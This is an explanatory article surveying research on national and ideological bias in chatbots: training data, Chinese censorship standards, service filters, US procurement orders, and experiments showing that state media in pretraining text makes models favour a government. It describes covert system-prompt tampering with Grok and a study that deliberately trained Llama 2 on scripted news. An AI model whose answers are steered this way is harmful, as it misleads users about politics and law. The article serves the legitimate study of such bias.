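# Detecting ideological and cultural bias in language models built in another country

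## Where a country's norms can enter a language model

A large language model is a program that has learned, from a very large amount of text, to predict which words come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek are language models that their makers have trained further to answer questions. A handful of companies, most of them in the United States and China, dominate the market, so most chatbot users rely on one that a foreign company built under foreign law. Many are third-country users, meaning citizens of neither the United States nor China who rely on a model from one or the other. Researchers who study ideological and cultural bias in these models want to know whether the answers favour one country's politics or treat one country's customs and laws as the norm, and where such a leaning comes from.

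American and Chinese chatbots can give opposed answers to a political question and still assume the same country's laws when answering a practical one. Asked in early 2025 whether Taiwan is a country, DeepSeek replied that Taiwan had "always been an inalienable part of China's sacred territory", while ChatGPT called the question complex and said that it depended on how one defines a country (Global Voices, *‘Let’s talk about something else’*, 2025). *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (Wang and Suresh, 2026) tested four American and three Chinese models on practical questions, using sixty short legal and administrative prompts that named no country. When told to give a single answer, the American models used US rules in 69.6% of their replies to English prompts, and the Chinese models did so in 81.1%. Without that instruction, the models more often compared countries or kept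 to generalities, and the share of US answers fell to 30% or less. A user in the Philippines, where English is an official language, may well get US rules from both countries' chatbots when asking in English how unemployment insurance works.

### How a chatbot comes to be

Developers first collect text, much of it from crawls, which are automated copies of public web pages. The content of this text depends on who publishes and who lets crawlers in. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) searched FineWeb, a large public training collection, for pages from news outlets that governments own, run or heavily influence. Among those pages in English, the share from outlets without editorial independence rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The last and steepest part of the rise came when editorially independent outlets blocked crawlers and most of the controlled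 ones did not. (These figures apply 2025 labels to every year; with 2022 labels, the share rises from 33% to 82%.) State media of all kinds still make up well under 1% of the collection's English pages. Developers then filter the text, for instance by deleting pages that contain listed words, which can include political terms as well as obscene ones.

In pretraining, the developer adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts this text well. The result is a base model, which continues a passage fluently but does not reliably answer a question. Norms enter at this stage through how often words appear together. If the English words "income tax" appear near the name of the American tax agency far more often than near that of the Philippine one, the model becomes more likely to produce the American name. Wang and Suresh suggest this as one possible cause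 of their result, though their design cannot test it. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) examined the final layer of Google's small model Gemma-2-2B and found that its most coherent cluster of word fragments came from English spelling before the nineteenth century, with the long "s" that looks like an "f". Miyashita infers that the training text held many digitised old documents. Google presumably did not intend to teach the model this spelling.

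Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. People write example answers, and raters pick the better of two replies. A second model learns to predict the raters' choices, and the developer trains the assistant to score well on those predictions. Some developers also write down principles and have a model revise its own drafts to fit them. A country's norms can enter through the people who write and rate the answers, since what sounds polite or balanced in California may not in Jakarta. They can also enter through the rules. For example, China requires generated content to agree with "socialist core values". Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, point out that post-training needs far less computing power than pretraining, and that its effects are shallower and easier to undo.

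Once the model is in service, the operator can place hidden instructions, called a system prompt, before every conversation. Changing them costs almost nothing. In Ball and Hackemann's main example, which is American, Elon Musk announced that he would "fix" answers he disagreed with from his company's model Grok. The model's tone shifted soon afterwards, apparently because the company had edited the system prompt.

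Service filters are programs separate from the model that inspect the question or the reply and can block either. Users sometimes see this happen. *What does DeepSeek say about the South China Sea?* (2025), published by the US-government-funded Radio Free Asia, describes an answer that appeared on the screen and was replaced almost at once by a stock refusal. The model had evidently produced an answer, and something outside the model removed it. The subject was not always blocked. When the Philippine newsroom GMA Integrated News asked DeepSeek who owns the West Philippine Sea, the part of the South China Sea inside the Philippines' exclusive economic zone, it replied that "the Philippines has the strongest legal claim" under international law.

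Filters also block requests that are not political. In *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026), the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 refused twenty questions about company reports when the researchers used the developer's own connection. Six were about Nintendo's report, which contains nothing sensitive. The model answered all twenty when the researchers sent them through an intermediary. Kimi is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its parameters. Running such a model on one's own machine avoids the service filters but not the effects of pretraining and post-training.

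Many chatbots now search the web and write their replies from the pages they find, so a news outlet can affect an answer long after training has ended. When Li and colleagues gave models articles from a country's state media, the models' answers on disputed territories moved towards that country's claims, though the study used older models such as GPT-4o. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (Carragher, 2026) examines which outlets chatbots cite when people ask in their own country's language. State-controlled outlets received 1.65 times as many citations as commercial outlets with similar traffic, mainly because of Russia and China. The study covered 2,961 citations from 16 countries, and Carragher presents the finding as a hypothesis for later work.

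Web search can also bring American norms into a model's replies. In *WildSEEK*, Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026) gave real users' English questions to three American models and counted the replies that assumed a US setting without any cue. The share was about 9% without web search and 13% with it.

### Steering, corpus bias and inherited defaults

Deliberate steering is bias that a government or developer intentionally introduces through rules, training targets, instructions or filters. Musk's changes to Grok are a clear example because he announced them. Corpus bias is bias that a model picks up from the mix of its training text without the developer intending it. For example, when publishers blocked crawlers to protect their articles, pages from state-controlled media became a larger share of the crawled text, and a developer who trains on a recent crawl gets that mix without choosing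 it.

An inherited default is a norm that persists because developers reuse earlier models, datasets, guidelines or benchmarks. Clear examples are hard to find, but *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) comes closest. It gave ten Chinese and ten American models two questionnaires on moral and social values. All twenty answered more like American respondents than like Chinese ones, and prompting in Chinese changed this only slightly. If Chinese developers built on American datasets or the output of American models, their models could have inherited American values from them. But training both groups of models on much of the same English web text would produce the same result, and the questionnaire answers are consistent with either explanation.

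A single phrase can fit more than one of these explanations. When PBS compared chatbots in early 2025, DeepSeek's reply on relations with the United States contained expressions such as "win-win cooperation" that a Chinese Foreign Ministry official had used at a news conference in 2021. DeepSeek may have trained its model to use this language. Or the expressions may be common in Chinese news, some of which the state scripts, and the model may have learned them from it. In that case, someone other than the developer intended the wording.

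Ball and Hackemann argue that a government that filters or scripts public text also shapes foreign models, because developers abroad unknowingly train on the altered text. They say this is why even Western models give censored answers when users write in Simplified Chinese. The same bias is then steering by the government but corpus bias from the American developer's point of view, so calling it "deliberate" explains little without saying who intended it. Likewise, a guideline that one company wrote on purpose becomes an inherited default when another company trains on answers shaped by that guideline.

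Miyashita proposes a different division. After finding offensive vocabulary in the parameters of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, Miyashita listed four possible causes:

- deliberate inclusion, where the developer chose or kept the material on purpose;
- known omission, where the developer knew of it and did not make removal a priority;
- inadvertent inclusion, where poor checking let it through;
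- differing definitions, where cultures or legal systems disagree about whether the material is a problem at all.

Miyashita attaches a different remedy to each: legal liability for the first, accountability for the second, better tools for the third and international standards for the fourth. The list concerns offensive words, not national leanings, but much of it carries over. Deliberate inclusion corresponds to steering and inadvertent inclusion to corpus bias. Known omission is a useful addition because it covers a company that has read the published audits and releases its next model with the same American defaults. That company can no longer say it was unaware of them, even if it never wanted them. Differing definitions matter most for questions like Taiwan's status, where an answer that one side considers correct is propaganda to the other, and whether it counts as biased depends on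 the baseline, the reference point used to judge it. The list covers one developer at a time, so it has no place for a state whose text ends up in other people's models, and an inherited default could fall under known omission or inadvertent inclusion, depending on what the later developer knew.

### What a biased model does

A model may withhold facts, as when DeepSeek's service removed the answer on the South China Sea. It may also judge countries unequally without withholding anything. *Geopolitical alignment* (2026) had models score policies that different governments endorsed. When GPT-5 also had to justify its scores, it gave American-backed policies an average of 82.2, Chinese-backed ones 70.2 and Russian-backed ones 65.7. DeepSeek showed little of this pattern when it returned only a number. When it had to give reasons, it scored American-backed policies at 74.8 and Chinese-backed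 ones at 61.5, which one would not expect from a model that simply sides with its own government.

A model may also default to one country's customs or laws. In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) wrote 44 questions whose answers vary from place to place, such as the emergency number or the legal drinking age, and put them to 32 models in 12 languages. In languages other than English, 50% of replies included the American answer, compared with the 26% expected by coincidence because some countries share that answer. Most often the American answer appeared unnecessarily alongside the correct local one, but in 6.5% of replies it replaced the local answer. This bias has no obvious political content, and it may do the most everyday harm. Wang and Suresh cite Canadian accountants who had to correct chatbot advice based on US tax law, and a British guide that warns of employment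 claims based on the wrong country's rules.

Models that give such answers often have the local answer available. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025), models did better when the prompt made the culture explicit than when it only used the local language, and adding one culturally specific word, such as a local dish or currency, removed much of the difference. The default is not always American. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) measured how often a model's reply to a subjective question changed once the user mentioned a home country. Few changes suggest that the model's default already suits that country. By this measure, the United States was never the closest culture for any model, and China was the closest for Alibaba's Qwen-32B. A model may default to one country's norms on questions of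 law and another's on questions of taste.

### Reading the measurements

The refusal rate, the number of questions a model declines divided by the number asked, is simple to compute but easy to misread. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) asked models about political figures, and some of the replies counted as refusals came from models that had no information about the person. Kimi refused or answered the same questions depending on the connection used, so a refusal rate applies to a model accessed in a particular way.

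Detecting unequal judgement requires a finer test, such as a forced-choice probe, which makes the model pick one of a few fixed answers. Researchers often measure the probability it gives each answer. *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) uses short scenes in which the countries can be swapped. In one, a country shoots down another country's military aircraft for entering its airspace, and the two governments disagree about whether the intrusion was a navigation error. The model must choose which country, A or B, acted more justifiably.

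The usual unit for the result is log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. If the model gives A a probability of 0.75 and B 0.25, the ratio is 3 and its logarithm is about 1.1. Equal probabilities give a score of 0, while +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 and +3 about 20 to 1. The chat version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 averaged +2.91 in China's favour on English prompts, or roughly 18 to 1.

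Models may prefer whichever option comes first, so Bladon and Bent ran every pair in both orders and averaged the scores. If a country scores +1.5 when listed first and +0.7 when listed second, the average of +1.1 is the preference, and position raises or lowers the score by 0.4. Bladon and Bent also asked which country acted less justifiably, because a model with a real preference should then choose the other letter.

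Log-odds can still show a preference between two answers that the model would almost never give. The base version of the French model Mistral gave the letters A and B a combined probability of only 0.0004. If A had 0.0003 of that and B had 0.0001, the log-odds in favor of A would be 1.1.

A model may agree with a statement however it is worded, so a test that asks for agreement should also include the reversed statement. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models*, asked models whether a formal American commitment to defend Taiwan would do more to preserve stability than to undermine it, and then asked the reverse. Agreeing both times shows only a tendency to agree. Mistral Small agreed most readily of the eleven models, but its combined score for the two wordings was +0.05, close to neutral on a scale from −2 (pro-China) to +2 (pro-US).

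Free-form answers are harder to count, so many researchers use a language model as a judge to score or compare them. Ceron and colleagues tested their judge against human labels across several kinds of failure. Of the failures the judge reported, 87% were real, and it caught 75% of those that people had found. If both figures hold for US framing, a measured rate of 9% would mean a true rate of 10% to 11%. Mor-Lan and colleagues checked 80 of their judge's decisions by hand and agreed with 92%. They also repeated the evaluation with a second judge and got almost the same scores for American bias, but both judges came from American companies, so the comparison would not have revealed failures that both judges miss. Wang and Suresh avoided model judges because a judge may itself assume a particular country by default. One bilingual annotator labelled all 2,520 answers, and a second, who independently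 labelled 150 of them, agreed 83% of the time.

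## The view that governments steer their country's models

The case for deliberate steering starts with China's detailed written rules on political content in language models. Developers must test their models for forbidden content before release, and the internet regulator can fine or close a service that breaks the rules. Chinese models refuse or distort answers on many of the subjects the rules cover, while American models answer the same questions. Corpus bias and inherited defaults are unintended, so no written rules call for them.

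### What China's rules require

The central text is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (*生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*), which took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires providers and users to uphold the "socialist core values". It forbids content that incites subversion or separatism, endangers national security or harms the country's image, as well as terrorist propaganda, pornography and harmful falsehoods. It also requires developers to prevent discrimination by nationality, including when they choose training data. Read literally, this requirement would rule out a model that systematically favours one country, although the only national image the article protects is China's.

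Article 2 limits the Measures to services for the public in mainland China, so they do not cover a user in Manila, even one who uses the same model as people in Beijing.

China requires services that can sway public opinion to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China before release. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) reports that 238 services did so in 2024.

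Two technical documents set out what an assessment involves. TC260, a national standards committee, published *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), usually cited as TC260-003. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), or GB/T 45654-2025, turned this into a national standard from November 2025. DeepSeek, Baidu and Alibaba's cloud company helped draft the standard. Both documents list 31 types of risk, but not all their figures are equally binding.

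| Figure | TC260-003 (2024) | GB/T 45654-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword list of at least 10,000 entries | Recommended | Reference appendix |
| Bank of at least 2,000 test questions | Recommended | Reference appendix |
| At least 90% of sampled answers free of all 31 risks | Required | Main text |
| Refusal of at least 95% of questions the model should refuse | Required | Reference appendix |
| Refusal of at most 5% of questions the model should answer | Required | Reference appendix |
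| No training source with over 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content | Required | Main text |

The letters GB/T mark a recommended standard, so even its main text is not law. The figures still matter for registration because, under TC260-003, companies are to submit an assessment based on its requirements when they register.

To run the content test, a developer draws at least 1,000 questions from the bank and checks the answers by hand, then repeats the process with automatic tools. An answer fails if it contains any of the 31 risks, which include separatism, age discrimination and copyright infringement. The pass mark is 90%, but a service could reach it while failing every question in the three categories that directly concern the political order: subversion, national security and image, and separatism. The bank needs only 50 questions in each of these categories, or 150 in total. If the bank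 holds 2,000 questions, a sample of 1,000 would include about 75 of them.

The refusal test closes this gap. The developer writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, with 20 or more for each of 17 risks, and tests the model on at least 300 of them. The model must refuse 95%, so it may answer at most 15 of 300. The same three political categories would supply about 36 of those questions, so a model that answered them all would fail.

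The 5% ceiling on refusals applies to a separate bank of at least 500 questions that the model should answer. The bank must cover China's political system, beliefs, national image, history and "heroic martyrs", so a model that declines every question about China will fail. It has to answer many of them, in words that pass the content test. A study that counts only refusals will therefore miss the rules' effect on the model's answers.

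The rules also cover training text. Besides dropping sources that exceed the 5% limit, developers must check at least 4,000 training items by hand, and 96% of them must pass. TC260-003 also forbids training on information that Chinese regulations block. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the draft of a companion standard, *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*. CSET interprets safety in the draft as including the censorship of criticism of Communist Party rule. If a developer deletes pages about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown for this reason, the model will lack the facts even though no one instructed it to hide them, and an outside tester could easily mistake the gap for corpus bias.

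The appendix to the 2025 standard calls for test questions in every language a service supports, and names English as an example. TC260-003 had no such clause. For people abroad, this addition may matter more than any of the percentages, because a developer that follows the appendix has a reason to control its English answers as well as its Chinese ones.

The regulator also checks what companies do. Pan and Xu quote its public report on a campaign that ran from April to July 2025. The company BaiChuan stopped using "questionable data sources" and adopted strict rules for crawling the web, and the security company 360 improved its blocking of politically sensitive and pornographic content. This is very direct evidence of steering, because the government itself names the companies and describes the changes they made to their data and filters under its supervision. But according to CSET's preface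 to the 2025 standard, it is unclear whether China can enforce the stricter measures, given the fierce competition among its developers.

### What Chinese models refuse and get wrong

Pan and Xu tested whether Chinese models behave as one would expect from these rules. They put together 145 questions on Chinese politics from three sources: events that censors had removed from social media, events in Human Rights Watch reports from 2015 to 2022, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually before it blocked the whole edition in 2015. They put the questions to four Chinese and five American models in 100 separate conversations each. They could not run the full number with Baidu's Ernie Bot, which they tested only in Chinese.

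With Chinese prompts, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. Among the American models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o never refused, and the highest rate was 2.8%, from Llama2-uncensored, a modified version of Meta's Llama 2. Chinese models also tended to give shorter answers, even when Pan and Xu excluded refusals.

They counted a reply as a refusal if it was short and contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "I cannot". This method agreed with human and model labels more than 90% of the time. The phrases also included "I do not know", so some of the refusals may be admissions of ignorance.

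Pan and Xu then looked for answers that missed the essential facts entirely. About 22% of DeepSeek's did. For BaiChuan and ChatGLM the figure was 8.32%, inside the 6% to 10% range of the American models, so this measure does not set every Chinese model apart. The wrong answers took three forms:

- Refutation, where the model disputes the question. Asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, one model replied that no official information in China identified him as such.
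- Avoidance, where the model leaves out the main point. An answer on internet censorship omitted the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites, and described the government as managing the internet "in accordance with the law".
- Fabrication, where the model invents something. One reply described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

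Refutation and avoidance fit the steering view well, though a model could also pick up official phrases from state media. Fabrication fits it badly, because no censor would have scripted the answer about Liu. That answer looks more like a guess by a model whose training text rarely mentions him. Pan and Xu note that models can produce wholly inaccurate answers when their training data is thin. Censorship may be why the text is thin, but in that case the state censored the Chinese web rather than steering the model itself.

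Chinese and American developers work under different laws, but they also have different training text, customers, budgets and hardware. Pan and Xu made three comparisons to see whether these other differences could explain the gap.

One test compared refusals in Chinese and English. If Chinese-language text were the cause, a model should refuse much more often in Chinese. The models did refuse more often in Chinese, but the difference was far smaller than that between Chinese and American models. GPT-4o, which must also have learned its Chinese from Chinese text, refused nothing. The weak point is the assumption that a gap in the training text affects a model mainly in the language of that text. A developer that trains on much more mainland text than its American rivals could produce a model with little information about dissidents in any language.

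Another test compared sensitive topics with less sensitive ones. Thirty of the 145 questions dealt with less sensitive matters, such as regulations, historical events and top leaders. Chinese models refused these much less often, and most of the gap with American models disappeared. This is good evidence that the models weren't refusing because they were technically weaker or because their makers had different customers in mind, since either should have led them to refuse these questions too. It is weaker evidence against corpus bias. Pan and Xu confirmed each of the thirty by checking that Baidu's censored search engine returned information on the topic, so the Chinese web covers these subjects, and a model trained on it without any political rules might also do better on them. But such a model would probably invent answers to the other questions more often than it refused them, so ignorance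 alone is a poor explanation for BaiChuan's 60% refusal rate.

The last comparison was by release date. ChatGLM was the only Chinese model in a version from before the Measures took effect, and it refused 10% of questions, while the three later Chinese models refused 32% to 60%. American models changed little over the same period. This comparison gives the most direct evidence of the rules' effect, but it relies on a single earlier model. Pan and Xu suggest that ChatGLM's academic origins may also explain its openness. Its 10% refusal rate also does not show how a Chinese model would behave without political rules, because the Measures built on decades of internet censorship.

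Pan and Xu conclude that regulation may be an important factor. They also caution that their study is observational, is too short to follow the same models through a change in the law, and does not establish that the rules caused the refusals. A stronger test would need to compare many Chinese models released before and after August 2023, or models that one developer made for two markets.

### Blocking by the service

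Pan and Xu sent their questions through programming interfaces, where a refusal may come from the model or from a filter around it. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues studied the filters separately in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (2026). With three experts on Chinese information controls, they wrote 80 questions likely to trigger censorship, each in English, Simplified Chinese (the mainland's script) and Traditional Chinese (Taiwan's). In March 2025, they used a program to type every question five times into the websites of five Chinese chatbots. They also recorded the data passing between the browser and the company's servers, so they could see text that the server sent but the page did not show.

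When Alibaba's Qwen was asked who leads China, the server sent an answer naming Xi Jinping, but the page showed only a warning about inappropriate content.

The table gives the share of the 80 questions that each service blocked at least once in five attempts.

| Service | English | Simplified Chinese | Traditional Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 74% | 76% | 83% |
| Kimi | 46% | 49% | 51% |
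| DeepSeek | 35% | 38% | 38% |
| Qwen | 20% | 30% | 28% |
| Doubao | 4% | 6% | 8% |

Experts chose these questions to provoke a reaction, so ordinary users would meet far fewer blocks than these rates suggest. Filters that inspected the question behaved almost identically every time. For example, four of the services consistently blocked a question in Chinese about Tiananmen Square in 1989 before the model could reply. Filters that inspected the answer were erratic because they depend on what the model writes each time. They blocked answers to 349 questions at least once, but only 29 of those questions were blocked in all five attempts. A single unblocked attempt therefore doesn't show that a service permits a topic.

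A political filter has to be built deliberately, so finding one is stronger evidence of intent than any refusal rate. However, it is evidence about the service and doesn't show whether the model itself withholds facts. Doubao's low figures don't show that it is open about politics either, since ByteDance could have trained the model to give cautious answers that a filter wouldn't need to block.

In a smaller check, Ablove and colleagues repeated the test in Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan and saw no difference in how the services blocked. The Measures do not require companies to apply the same blocking outside mainland China. Companies may simply find it cheaper to run one system for everyone, but people in Singapore still get filters designed for the mainland public.

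### Official views in willing answers

A model can also answer every question and still convey a government's views, which neither refusals nor blocks would reveal. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1*, using 1,200 open questions based on Chinese-language news. They removed names, places and dates, so a story about layoffs at one factory became a question about the social effects of layoffs in general. They asked DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini-high the questions in English and both Chinese scripts. GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, labelled an answer as propaganda if it found even a slight trace on any of five criteria, such as slogans or one-sided choice of facts.

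The judge labelled 6.83% of DeepSeek's Simplified Chinese answers and 4.83% of the OpenAI model's as propaganda. In Traditional Chinese the rates were 2.42% and 1.58%. In English both rates were close to zero, with one labelled answer from DeepSeek and two from the OpenAI model. The labelled answers included some on culture and tourism, where readers would hardly expect politics. DeepSeek also added thirteen official Chinese terms that were not in the Simplified Chinese questions, while the OpenAI model added two.

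China's rules for its developers cannot explain the OpenAI model's 4.83%. The cause, whether Chinese text on the web or the way the judge scores answers, probably affected DeepSeek's result too. That leaves a gap of about two percentage points between the models that might be due to DeepSeek's developer. On a rough calculation that treats the answers as independent, a gap of that size would occur by chance about 4% of the time, and the smaller gap in Traditional Chinese about 14% of the time.

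The result on hostility to the United States is clearer. The judge found it in 5% of DeepSeek's Simplified Chinese answers and in none of the OpenAI model's answers in any language. But OpenAI models wrote the questions, gave half of the answers and judged all of them. A single human annotator checked a sample and mostly agreed with the judge. The researchers work at Taiwan AI Labs and Taiwan's National Defense University, and Taiwan is hardly neutral. Repeating the study with a judge and annotators from elsewhere would help, especially because the 5% ceiling on refusals gives Chinese developers a reason to produce this kind of answer.

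### Steering in the United States

The American government has no registration system for chatbots, but it uses its purchasing power to influence them. The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an executive order of 23 July, requires agencies to buy only models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Truth-seeking means putting "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" first. Ideological neutrality, as the policy database AGORA summarises it, means that developers must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments in a model's output. The order allows exceptions for national security systems.

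As written, the order forbids steering, but its opening section makes that harder to accept. There the White House singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as one of the "most pervasive and destructive" ideologies in AI, which tells companies which kind of answer could lose them a federal contract. They have less reason to worry about leanings the order does not name, such as a habit of judging American foreign policy favorably.

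The Office of Management and Budget's guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (December 2025), directs companies that seek federal contracts to measure and disclose political bias in their models, according to the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts to measure their model's political bias* (2025). Hickok (2026) objects that the guidance lets companies evaluate themselves and does little to examine existing contracts. TC260-003 also lets Chinese developers assess themselves, although their regulator conducts its own audits as well.

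China's system covers every public chatbot on the mainland and protects the state from criticism, whereas the American order covers only what federal agencies buy. The order could still affect people elsewhere if a company complies by changing the one model it sells to everybody. Researchers could look for such an effect by comparing versions of the same American models from before and after July 2025. That would be a stronger test than Pan and Xu's comparison by release date, which set one early Chinese model against three different later ones.

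Companies can also steer their models without any government involvement. Musk announced his changes to Grok, but his company, xAI, said another change was unauthorised. In May 2025, Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI said someone had altered the system prompt to direct a specific response on a political topic, and it promised to publish Grok's prompts from then on. Neither case involves a preference for the United States over other countries, so they are weak evidence for national steering.

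Chinese critics make that broader accusation. In February 2023 the state-run newspaper China Daily warned that ChatGPT could help the American government spread disinformation and manipulate global narratives, but it offered no measurements. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has since supported part of the critics' argument by calling for leading open models "founded on American values", which anyone in the world could download. However, the plan came too late to explain the American leanings that researchers had already measured, and it cannot easily explain why Chinese models answer questionnaires on values much as Americans do.

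### From a rule to its effects

A written rule is better evidence of intent than any pattern of answers, because it has an author, a date and usually a stated purpose. Without a written rule, a tester has to guess the motive from the model's answers. Not finding a rule proves little, since a company can change a system prompt in private.

A rule is a much poorer guide to how a model behaves. The same Measures apply to Baidu and ByteDance, yet Baidu-Chat blocked 186 of the 240 versions of Ablove and colleagues' questions, while ByteDance's Doubao blocked 14. Some of that difference may come from how each company divides the work between the model and the filter, but the size of the rule's effect clearly depends on decisions that the rule leaves to each company. The text of a rule also doesn't determine where it has effects, as the filters in Singapore show. Nor does it show how the model would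 have behaved without the rule. A Chinese developer that trained on the mainland's censored web and had no political instructions would probably still produce a model with little to say about Liu Xiaobo.

Steering also applies to a limited range of subjects. China's rules give developers a reason to protect China's political system, territory and image. They don't explain why Chinese models assume American law when someone asks in English about unemployment insurance, or why DeepSeek scored American-backed policies above Chinese-backed ones when it had to explain its scores. Training a model to be cautious about China might affect its answers about other countries, but it would hardly push them towards the United States. Steering is the best explanation for blocked answers and for many of the refusals on Chinese politics, but the American leanings of Chinese models need a different explanation.

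## The view that state-controlled media shapes models through training text

A government may also influence models it has no power to regulate, as Ball and Hackemann say. In *State media control influences large language models*, published in Nature, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that this already happens through training text. China's government scripts news, censors rival accounts and makes the scripted news free to read, so developers abroad collect a lot of it. If they are right, a Chinese-speaking user in Malaysia could get Beijing's account of Chinese politics from an American chatbot.

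The paper contains six studies. Five trace the process for China, and the sixth looks for the same pattern in 37 other countries.

### State text in the training data

In the first study, Waight and colleagues measured how much state-coordinated media a public training collection contains. They started with two sets of articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected: 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to government scripts, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political doctrine. They compared both sets with the Chinese part of CulturaX, a large collection of web pages that developers can download.

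The comparison breaks each document into overlapping sequences of five words and scores each pair of documents from 0 to 1 by how much their sequences overlap. Two articles that each contain 500 distinct sequences and share 100 of them would score 0.2, the threshold for a match. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One saw signs of copying in 86% of them and the other in 95%.

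About 3.1 million of the 189 million Chinese documents (1.64%) matched, roughly 41 times the number of documents that CulturaX takes from Chinese Wikipedia. Pages about football or the weather matched at about the average rate, but pages that mentioned political leaders or institutions matched at rates from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked those sites would still have collected most of this text. Most matching documents were only partly copied, so the copied share of words is probably lower than 1.64%. However, the two sets of articles cover only part of what the Chinese state writes, and no count of matches can include the criticism that censors deleted.

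OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so the second study looked for traces of it in their models. Waight and colleagues picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of the state articles and 1,000 typical of other Chinese web pages. They gave each model the first ten words of each phrase and checked whether it completed the rest almost exactly. Five models from the two companies did this for 3% to nearly 10% of the state phrases, at least as often as for the phrases typical of other pages.

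The models had very probably seen the state phrases in training, though perhaps sometimes on pages that quoted official language to criticise it. They are unlikely to have guessed the endings just because official language is repetitive, since the state phrases were harder to guess than the ordinary ones. In CulturaX, 6% of the state openings had only one continuation, compared with 44% of the ordinary openings.

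### What state text does to a model

The third study tested whether such text changes a model's answers. Training a large model twice, with and without state media, would have cost too much. Waight and colleagues instead took Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta with 13 billion parameters and very little Chinese in its training text, and continued its pretraining on Chinese documents. They made three versions:

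- one trained on scripted news;
- one trained on other articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length;
- one trained on random Chinese web pages, without those that overlapped with the state articles.

All three then received the same short post-training in English so that they could answer questions. GPT-4o compared their answers to 144 questions about China, asked in Chinese, with the answers of a Llama 2 that had received only the post-training. After only 6,400 training examples, the version trained on scripted news gave the answer more favourable to China's government almost 80% of the time, compared with about half if the added text had made no difference. The other two versions also moved in China's favour, but less.

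The table summarises their answers to one question after 64,000 examples.

| Added training text | Answer to "Is China an autocracy?" |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, with power concentrated in the central government |
| Random Chinese web pages | Yes, with a government led by the Communist Party |
| Other state-controlled news | No, it is a socialist state with a hybrid system |
| Scripted news | No, it is a democracy that reflects "people's democracy" |

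Single answers from such a small model can mislead, so the average over 144 questions is better evidence. For example, when asked whether China's local elections are fair, the version trained on random web pages replied that China has a multi-party system, which official media is unlikely to claim.

The gap between scripted and other state-controlled news suggests that the government's wording matters, not just whether an article is Chinese or about politics. But the matching used very broad topics, such as "local politics", so the scripted articles may also have covered different events.

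The experiment differs from commercial training in ways that probably exaggerate the effect. Llama 2 was trained on the Chinese text last, and models tend to retain recent text best, whereas commercial training mixes such text with everything else. The effect of the scripted news also weakened when Waight and colleagues translated the post-training examples into Chinese, and commercial developers presumably post-train in Chinese as well as English. The main result did hold for a newer model, Llama 3.1.

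The added text affected answers most in Chinese, less in Japanese, which shares many characters with Chinese, and least in Korean and English. Waight and colleagues therefore predicted that if commercial models had absorbed Chinese state media, they would describe China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English.

### Asking the same question in two languages

The fourth study compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same political questions asked in Chinese and in English. The answers were translated so that each pair appeared in a single language, and nine research assistants chose the one that reflected better on the person, institution or country in question. For questions about China, the assistants chose the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time. For questions about other countries, they did so 52.8% of the time, which is close to chance, although they clearly preferred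 the answer to the Chinese prompt for some of these questions and the answer to the English prompt for others.

Waight and colleagues then used language models as judges to cover more systems. The answer to the Chinese prompt was more favourable to China in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. The percentage was higher for each company's larger model. Several models also gave more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese, as one would expect if they had learned from the media of a friendly government. Answers about the United States and Britain showed no clear pattern.

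The fifth study repeated the test with questions that real people had asked. It used 822 prompts from WildChat, a public record of conversations with ChatGPT, and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All the prompts and questions mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. The models again gave more favourable answers in Chinese. Only about 1.7% of the Chinese conversations in WildChat began with Chinese politics. About half of these were requests to write something, such as a school essay, so people who never used a chatbot may read some of the models' wording.

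### Other countries and newer models

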